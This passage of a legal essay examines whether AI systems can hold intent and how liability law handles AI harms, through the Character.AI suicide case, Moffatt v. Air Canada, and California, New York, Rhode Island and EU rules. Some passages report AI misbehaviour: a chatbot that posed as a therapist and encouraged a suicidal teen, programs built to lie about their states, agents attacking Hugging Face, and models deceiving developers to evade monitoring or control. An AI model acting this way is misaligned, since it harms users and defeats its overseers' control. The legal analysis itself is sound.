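This is more convincing for purpose than for knowledge. Software that makes no predictions cannot regard the delay to other drivers as almost certain, so it cannot obliquely intend that delay under Ashton's definition. Experts who study the rewards and the simulated roads are also mostly studying the developer's decisions.

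### Lagioia and Sartor's case for software

In *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, Lagioia and Sartor (2019) argue that software can have the mental states relevant to criminal law. They divide awareness into perceiving the surroundings, understanding them and projecting what will happen next, and argue that machines can do all three. For intention, they rely on a type of program that stores its beliefs, goals and chosen plans. In their example, someone tells such a program to buy a piece of music at the lowest price it can find in 15 minutes. When the time is up, the program forms a belief about which seller is cheapest and an intention to buy from that seller.

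Researchers have suggested three ways to prove a program's intention. Investigators can inspect the program, but its state at the time of the act may no longer be available. They can ask the program to report its own states, but a developer could build one that lies when the truth would reduce profits. Or a court can presume that the program intended the natural and probable consequences of what it did, but this would blur the distinction between murder and manslaughter. Ashton recounts that English judges applied a similar rule to people in *DPP v Smith* (1961), where they held that a defendant intended a foreseeable result if it was a natural consequence of his action. The law soon changed, he writes, because the rule blurred the same distinction.

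Lagioia and Sartor think a program's state of mind matters because it affects how to prevent harm. They imagine two medical robots that each give a patient a fatal drug. One does not know the patient is allergic to it, while the other knows the drug will kill the patient and gives it anyway, perhaps to save the cost of treatment. Preventing the first death requires a more capable robot or a narrower job, while preventing the second requires a robot that will not adopt such a goal.

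Their real case is the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists in Switzerland ran in 2014. Each week it spent up to $100 in bitcoin on a random item from an illicit online market. It bought fake jeans, cigarettes and ten ecstasy pills, which the artists put on display. A prosecutor seized the program and the pills, then dropped the case, reasoning that the public interest in the questions the exhibition raised justified possessing the drugs. The prosecutor based this decision on what the artists had done and why, not on the fact that the program chose at random and so did not aim to buy drugs in particular.

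### Reading the machine as evidence about its makers

Mukherjee and Chang propose a legal concept called "operational agency", in which an AI system's features can reveal what people intended, foresaw and guarded against. They hold that the system itself cannot have a guilty mind. They call the concept a "permeable" legal fiction because a court would look through the system to the people behind it, whereas a company's legal personality often shields the people inside.

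A system's goals would serve as evidence of intent. If its developer rewarded it for getting round copyright protection, that would suggest a specific intent to infringe, while a goal of maximising user engagement regardless of the consequences might suggest only recklessness or negligence. Its ability to predict would be evidence of what its developer could foresee, especially if its logs contained warnings. Its safety features would show how much care the developer had taken. In the case of the van, a claimant would ask what the developer had rewarded, whether the 98% estimate appeared in the logs, and why no safety feature stopped the software from crossing on red.

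The evidence is weaker for higher grades of fault. A warning that nobody read shows what a developer should have known, which may establish negligence but not knowledge or recklessness. Mukherjee and Chang also describe a system's goals as "the encoded, operational will of its human creators". That description is fair for a reward that somebody wrote, but much less so for a habit the system picked up in training.

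One of their own examples has the same limit. In October 2023, a self-driving car made by Cruise dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it. Its sensors had tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision and made the car pull over as usual. The record is good evidence that the safety routine was badly designed, but it is no evidence that anybody at Cruise intended the result.

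### Whether the finding changes anything

If the van hits a cyclist, a court might find, after weeks of expert evidence, that the van directly intended to run the light. But the van has no money and a court cannot usefully punish it, so the company that built or deployed it would have to pay. If that company was careless, the cyclist could have won without the finding, and under strict liability she would not have had to prove carelessness either. Trying to prove the van's intent adds expert witnesses, arguments over definitions and a real chance of error. It could also encourage developers to build agents that write down less of their reasoning.

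This is a serious objection to any proposal that requires a finding about the machine, though operational agency largely avoids it. Lagioia and Sartor can answer that the two medical robots need different repairs, but an engineer or regulator could discover that without a trial. O'Keefe and colleagues have a better answer for government. They want to find out, before anyone uses an agent there, whether it will break the law, and compensation is not the main concern.

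The best reply is that some wrongs cannot be identified without knowing the purpose of the act. Ashton gives spoofing as an example, and Ashton and Franklin add conduct intended to drive competitors out of business. They argue that some laws become unenforceable if courts refuse to identify intent in an algorithm. Discrimination raises a similar problem. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), an American law that disadvantages one race is unconstitutional only if legislators adopted it for that purpose.

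O'Keefe and colleagues propose a fallback that would avoid mental states altogether, but it fails for wrongs such as spoofing. Their proposal is a variant of an existing offence, called "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the original. An agent would commit it by making a false statement when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm. That works because a court can recognise a false statement without asking why anyone made it. Without the intent to cancel, however, spoofing is just placing an order and cancelling it, which high-frequency traders do lawfully all day. Requiring developers to take reasonable care does not help either, because they cannot prevent spoofing unless they can tell a decoy from an ordinary order.

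The reply is right about these wrongs, but there are not many of them. Anyone can recognise a van running a red light, a break-in at a server or a false accusation against a nurse without knowing the program's purpose. Where purpose does define the wrong, a court could often consider only purpose, and not whether the program was aware of a risk. Purpose is also easier to test than awareness, for example by rerunning a trading program without its suspected decoy orders. But the American spoofing statute does not cover programs, so even a clear result would not make anyone liable unless a court could attribute the program's purpose to its owner or legislators changed the rule.

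## Claims and statutes that need no intention from the machine

Spoofing is unusual because nobody can recognise it without knowing what the trader was trying to do. Negligence and product liability, which cover most accidental harm, do not depend on anyone's purpose. Megan Garcia relied mainly on these rules when she sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in Florida in 2024.

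In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that her son had spent his last months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She said his "companion" took part in sexual role-play and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, it never told him to talk to a human being, and the app had no way of alerting an adult. On his last night he asked what it would say if he could "come home" to it right away. It answered "Please do, my sweet king", and Garcia found him minutes later.

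Garcia's main claims did not depend on how the chatbot interpreted "come home." If a person had sent that message, their interpretation would have mattered to a prosecutor, because Florida treats deliberately assisting a suicide as manslaughter, and someone who thought the boy was talking about a visit would not have deliberately assisted one. The chatbot's interpretation is even harder to determine, since almost any romantic character in a story would have replied the same way.

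### What Garcia had to prove

Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed most of the case to proceed. Like the judge in Starbuck's case against Google, she had to take the claimant's allegations as true at that stage. Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* quotes and criticises her order.

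For negligence, Garcia had to show that the defendants owed her son a duty of care, that they breached it, and that the breach caused his death. Conway found a duty because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. To show a breach, Garcia could point to missing safeguards, such as age checks, and a jury would have asked whether a careful company would have included them. On causation, the jury would have decided whether her son would have lived if the company had taken more care, and whether a suicide was a foreseeable result of leaving the safeguards out. The chatbot's messages are important evidence on both points, but only because of how a 14-year-old would have taken them.

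A product liability claim requires a defect in the product instead of a breach of duty. Lawyers disagree about whether an app is a product, since courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* also emphasises this limit. On this view, the lack of an age check could be a defect, but the message "Please do, my sweet king" probably could not. The message could still help to show what resulted from the missing age check.

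Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This objection is fair for some of Garcia's allegations. She complained that characters insisted they were real people, which is both a design choice and something the characters said. The objection is less convincing for age checks, which a company can add without changing what the characters say.

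Garcia also claimed that the defendants had failed to warn of the app's dangers. Conway let this claim proceed because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known about the dangers. A jury deciding the claim would have had to consider what the company knew or should have known, and what Garcia would have done if warned.

Some of her other claims required a state of mind, but always that of the people behind the chatbot. She accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires knowledge. Google had decided in 2021 not to launch an earlier version of the technology, after employees worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to its output. Conway thought this could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Goldman replies that Google may have believed later changes had solved the problem, but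 a judge could consider that possibility only once there was evidence. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, holding that the company's conduct was not outrageous enough and was not directed at Garcia herself.

### The ruling on speech

The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive speech. According to the Free Speech Center at MTSU, Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert this right on its users' behalf. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, she explained that the defendants had to show *how* the app resembled other protected media, not just compare it to them.

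Goldman finds this baffling, because speech is words strung together. He is right that the sentences look like speech, and Conway might have done better to ask whose speech it was. She noted that a chatbot is not a "person" protected by the Bill of Rights, although nobody had claimed that it was. The companies have their own free speech rights, and Goldman thinks they gave up some of their best arguments by relying on their users' rights instead.

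The speech ruling affects whether a claimant has to prove intent. When the U.S. Supreme Court protects harmful speech, it often does so by requiring proof of a mental state, as it did for threats in *Counterman v. Colorado*. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state cannot punish someone for advocating lawbreaking unless they intended to incite it imminently and were likely to succeed. If a court applied a similar rule to a chatbot's encouragement, a claimant like Garcia would have to prove that someone intended the encouragement, and possibly no one did. A company could then use the First Amendment to make claimants prove intent, which negligence law does not require.

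No higher court considered the question. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as the free speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Conway dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties told her they had settled (Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026)). Legal Newsline reports that they released few details. In February, Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* still described the settlement as "pending", while lawyers fought over their fees. The case shows that a claimant can get past the first stage without alleging anything about a chatbot's mind, but no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused the death.

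### An airline that blamed its chatbot

Jake Moffatt did win, though much less was at stake. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Its reply linked to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

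The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that Moffatt had proved all five. If Moffatt had alleged fraud, Rivers would have needed to find that someone at the airline knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

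He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages. (The calculation contains two small errors in addition, and correcting them would have given Moffatt another $20.)

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's interpretation of an argument that the airline never explained, though people often quote it as Air Canada's own. The argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because employers are generally liable for what their staff tell customers.

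Rivers required less proof of carelessness than the judge in *Walters v. OpenAI*, who wanted evidence of what a careful company would have done. Air Canada had told Rivers nothing about how its chatbot worked or how anyone had tested it. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, mostly because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. That is a good reason to consider Moffatt's reliance reasonable, but weaker evidence that the airline was careless. In practice, the result was close to strict liability. A company that produced records of its testing might do better, particularly in a court with stricter rules of evidence.

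### California's ban on blaming the AI

In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 316 to stop defendants there from making Air Canada's argument. Under the resulting *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant "may not assert" that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The ban was a precaution, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had used the defence successfully and gave *Moffatt* as an example of a failed attempt. But the defence has some basis in ordinary tort law. Someone who carelessly starts a chain of events may escape liability if an independent cause later breaks the chain, such as a stranger's deliberate and unforeseeable crime. A developer might have tried to argue that its AI agent was an independent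 cause of this kind.

The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) illustrates the rule with a hypothetical company, XYZ, whose navigation software accelerates at an unmarked road closure and injures a pedestrian. XYZ skipped safety tests to save money. The pedestrian can win by proving that XYZ was careless and that its carelessness caused the accident. XYZ cannot defend itself by saying that its software "decided" to accelerate.

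Under the section, defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can argue that someone else was partly to blame. XYZ, for example, could point out that the car's manufacturer had not fitted a manual override. TechNet, an industry group, objected that earlier drafts of the bill would create strict liability, but legislators amended it in September 2025 to preserve these defences expressly, and claimants still have to prove every element of their case.

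A developer may not argue to jurors that its agent acted on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The line between these arguments is narrow, since both would often rest on the same evidence. The ban on the first argument matters most when a company could foresee that its agent might misbehave without instructions, as OpenAI arguably could by the time its agents attacked Hugging Face.

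AB 316 also does not help a claimant who has to prove a state of mind. A public figure who sues over a chatbot's false accusation must still prove that someone at the company acted with actual malice. The company can deny this without blaming the AI, because actual malice is part of the claim.

### Crimes "if a human had done it"

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models but does not set out who pays for harm. According to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, all developers it covers must report serious incidents, and large developers must also publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single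 incident.

The model must also have done one of three things: helped someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human"; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that this definition replaced an earlier definition of harm, which explicitly referred to crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

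A clause that names crimes instead of mental states still depends on mental states, because murder and theft both include one. Suppose a model that runs a hospital network switches off the alarms in several wards to save electricity, and 60 patients die. If a human technician had done this knowing that patients would die, it would be murder. If the technician had honestly believed that the alarms were spares, it would be a mistake, and perhaps manslaughter, which is not on the list. Deciding whether the clause covers the deaths therefore requires deciding what the imaginary technician was thinking. Florida's attorney general left the same question open when he said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person.

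A regulator could fill the gap by attributing to the technician whatever the model had in place of knowledge, such as an internal state that tracked the danger to patients. That would require the kind of evidence that O'Keefe and Ashton discuss. The regulator could instead ask what most people who behaved like the model would have known, which is easier but may be a poor guide to a program. Or it could ignore the mental element and count any unsupervised killing on this scale. That would be the most sensible policy for safety reporting, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "murder".

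The vagueness matters less here than it would in a criminal trial, because the definition mainly determines which risks developers have to study and report, and a developer that is unsure about a risk can include it. The vagueness would matter more if a company had failed to report the 60 deaths and argued that they were an accident. California and New York partly avoid that argument by also requiring reports whenever a loss of control over a model causes death or injury, without any comparison to a human.

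Other parts of the definitions depend on purpose more directly. Developers must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against them "to subvert" their controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Applying that rule requires distinguishing a model that misleads its developer to escape monitoring from one that simply gets things wrong. Rerunning the model without monitoring might help, since a model that was trying to escape it should then have less reason to mislead. Neither Act defines "cyberattack", and the word arguably implies an aim too.

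People who suffer harm cannot sue under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The attorney general enforces it and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible. California's AB 316 would prevent a developer from arguing that the model itself was that factor, but the RAISE Act has no similar rule.

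### Rhode Island's presumption

A Rhode Island bill, the General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would have made developers of very large models liable for injuries the models caused to non-users, however careful the developers had been. Liability would have applied only if the model's conduct would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" did it. The bill excluded harm that the user, or a company that had modified the model, intended or could reasonably have anticipated. According to the General Assembly's press release, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), the sponsors wanted to help victims of accidents for which the user was not to blame and who would struggle to prove that the developer was careless.

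This is strict liability for the developer, but only if the *model* behaved badly. It resembles an employer's liability for an employee's wrongdoing, and so fills the gap in Ayres and Balkin's comparison between programs and employees. A developer could defend itself by showing that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job.

Unlike the legislators in California and New York, the bill's drafters dealt with the mental element openly. The court had to presume that the system had the relevant state of mind if a person who acted as it did in similar circumstances would have had it. The developer could rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems cannot have mental states.

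An AI system controlling a building's doors might lock a courier in a storeroom for three hours. False imprisonment requires an intention to confine someone. If the system had a camera in the room and kept the door locked while the courier waved at it, a jury would probably find that a human guard doing the same would have intended to confine him. The developer could try to show that the video never reached the model, and could bring experts to argue that the model had no internal representation of a person in the room. Under the bill, courts would therefore have had to examine the machine's state of mind again, although the developer would have had to prove its side of the case.

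However, the presumption would have made little difference, because the 2025 bill covered only injuries that would count as actual harm in an ordinary negligence claim. A courier who was merely delayed and annoyed would get nothing, even if he proved intent. If he broke his wrist trying to get out, he could claim negligence by arguing that a careful guard would have looked at the camera, and he would not need to prove what the system intended.

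A Senate committee held the 2025 version of the bill for further study that March, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). In February 2026, House members introduced a revised version, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026). It drops the limits on model size and type of injury, so the presumption would matter more. Both versions exclude defamation.

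The revised bill would also give developers a new and complete defence, even to claims under existing law, if the model met the human standard. Suppose a company knows about a cheap repair that would make its driving software much safer, but leaves it out because the software already drives as well as a careful person. Today, someone injured by the software could sue the company for negligence. Under the 2026 bill the claim would fail, although the bill's original purpose was to make it easier for victims to recover damages.

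### "Objective" or "effect" in EU law

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act (2024) has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The recitals, which explain the Act, add that the company need not have intended the harm.

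Legislators added "effect" so that a regulator could act without finding that anyone wanted to distort a decision. But the word "purposefully" remains, and it is unclear whose purpose it refers to. In its guidelines on the ban, the European Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without any human intending it to. If such techniques count as purposeful, the purpose must lie in how they work, which is close to a functional intention.

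A separate ban in the same article avoids this difficulty because it does not mention purposeful techniques. It covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again with the objective or effect of distorting behaviour. It would fit Garcia's allegations better, since a regulator could concentrate on her son's age and on what the conversations did to him. The penalty is a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In setting the fine, authorities must consider whether the company broke the rule intentionally or negligently, so the company's state of mind affects the amount even where it does not affect whether the company broke the law.

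The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) concerns compensation and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a point that was open to argument in Garcia's case. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after its release.

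The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This is a better use of presumptions than Rhode Island's, because the company probably has test records that would show whether its product was unsafe, but may have no good evidence about what its model intended.

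Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so the Directive could cover someone whom a chatbot made seriously ill. But the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, and a developer might argue that a chatbot's harmful advice is only information. European courts may therefore face the same problem as Conway did in separating an app's design from the content it produces.

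### Purpose, punishment and unavoidable harm

Replacing purpose with effect works for manipulation because the effect on the victim is most of what makes it wrong. It can also work for some trading offences. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and a regulator can show this from trading records. But a trader can defend an order by showing that he had legitimate reasons for it and followed accepted market practice, so his purpose matters again, though he has to prove it. A firm whose trading program had learned its own strategy might struggle to give any reasons, which seems fair if the sanction is a fine but not if it is prison.

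Effects are a poorer substitute for intent when the reason for an effect determines whether it is lawful, as with racial discrimination under *Washington v. Davis*. If officials let an AI system choose a policy, a court could not use a test of reasonable care to decide whether the choice was discriminatory in this sense. Legislators could instead prohibit policies with unequal effects, as they have in some areas, such as employment, but that rule is broader and has its own drawbacks.

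Punitive damages also require more than a defective product. In California a claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must generally tie that misconduct to an officer, a director or a manager with real authority. Garcia accused Character Technologies of "reckless disregard" for children's safety, and quoted Shazeer's remark that he wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". A jury might infer that he had ignored known dangers, though a careful founder could also want to launch quickly. Proof that the chatbot had meant harm would not have satisfied the California rule, since a chatbot is not a manager of the company. That seems right, because punitive damages are meant to punish people who knew better.

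Victims are hardest to compensate when the company took all reasonable care. A negligence claim then fails, and AB 316 does not change that. American claims for defective design usually fail too, unless the claimant can describe a feasible safer design. Under the EU Directive, taking care is no defence, but a company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Member states can remove this defence. AI developers will often want to use it, but they will find it difficult to claim that a danger was undiscoverable once researchers have published experiments demonstrating it.

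Rhode Island's 2025 bill would have covered some unavoidable harm, since a model can behave worse than a careful human even when its developer made no mistakes. But neither that bill nor the Directive would help the nurse who lost her job over a false email, because the bill excludes defamation and the Directive does not cover purely financial loss. She would still have to prove that someone was careless.
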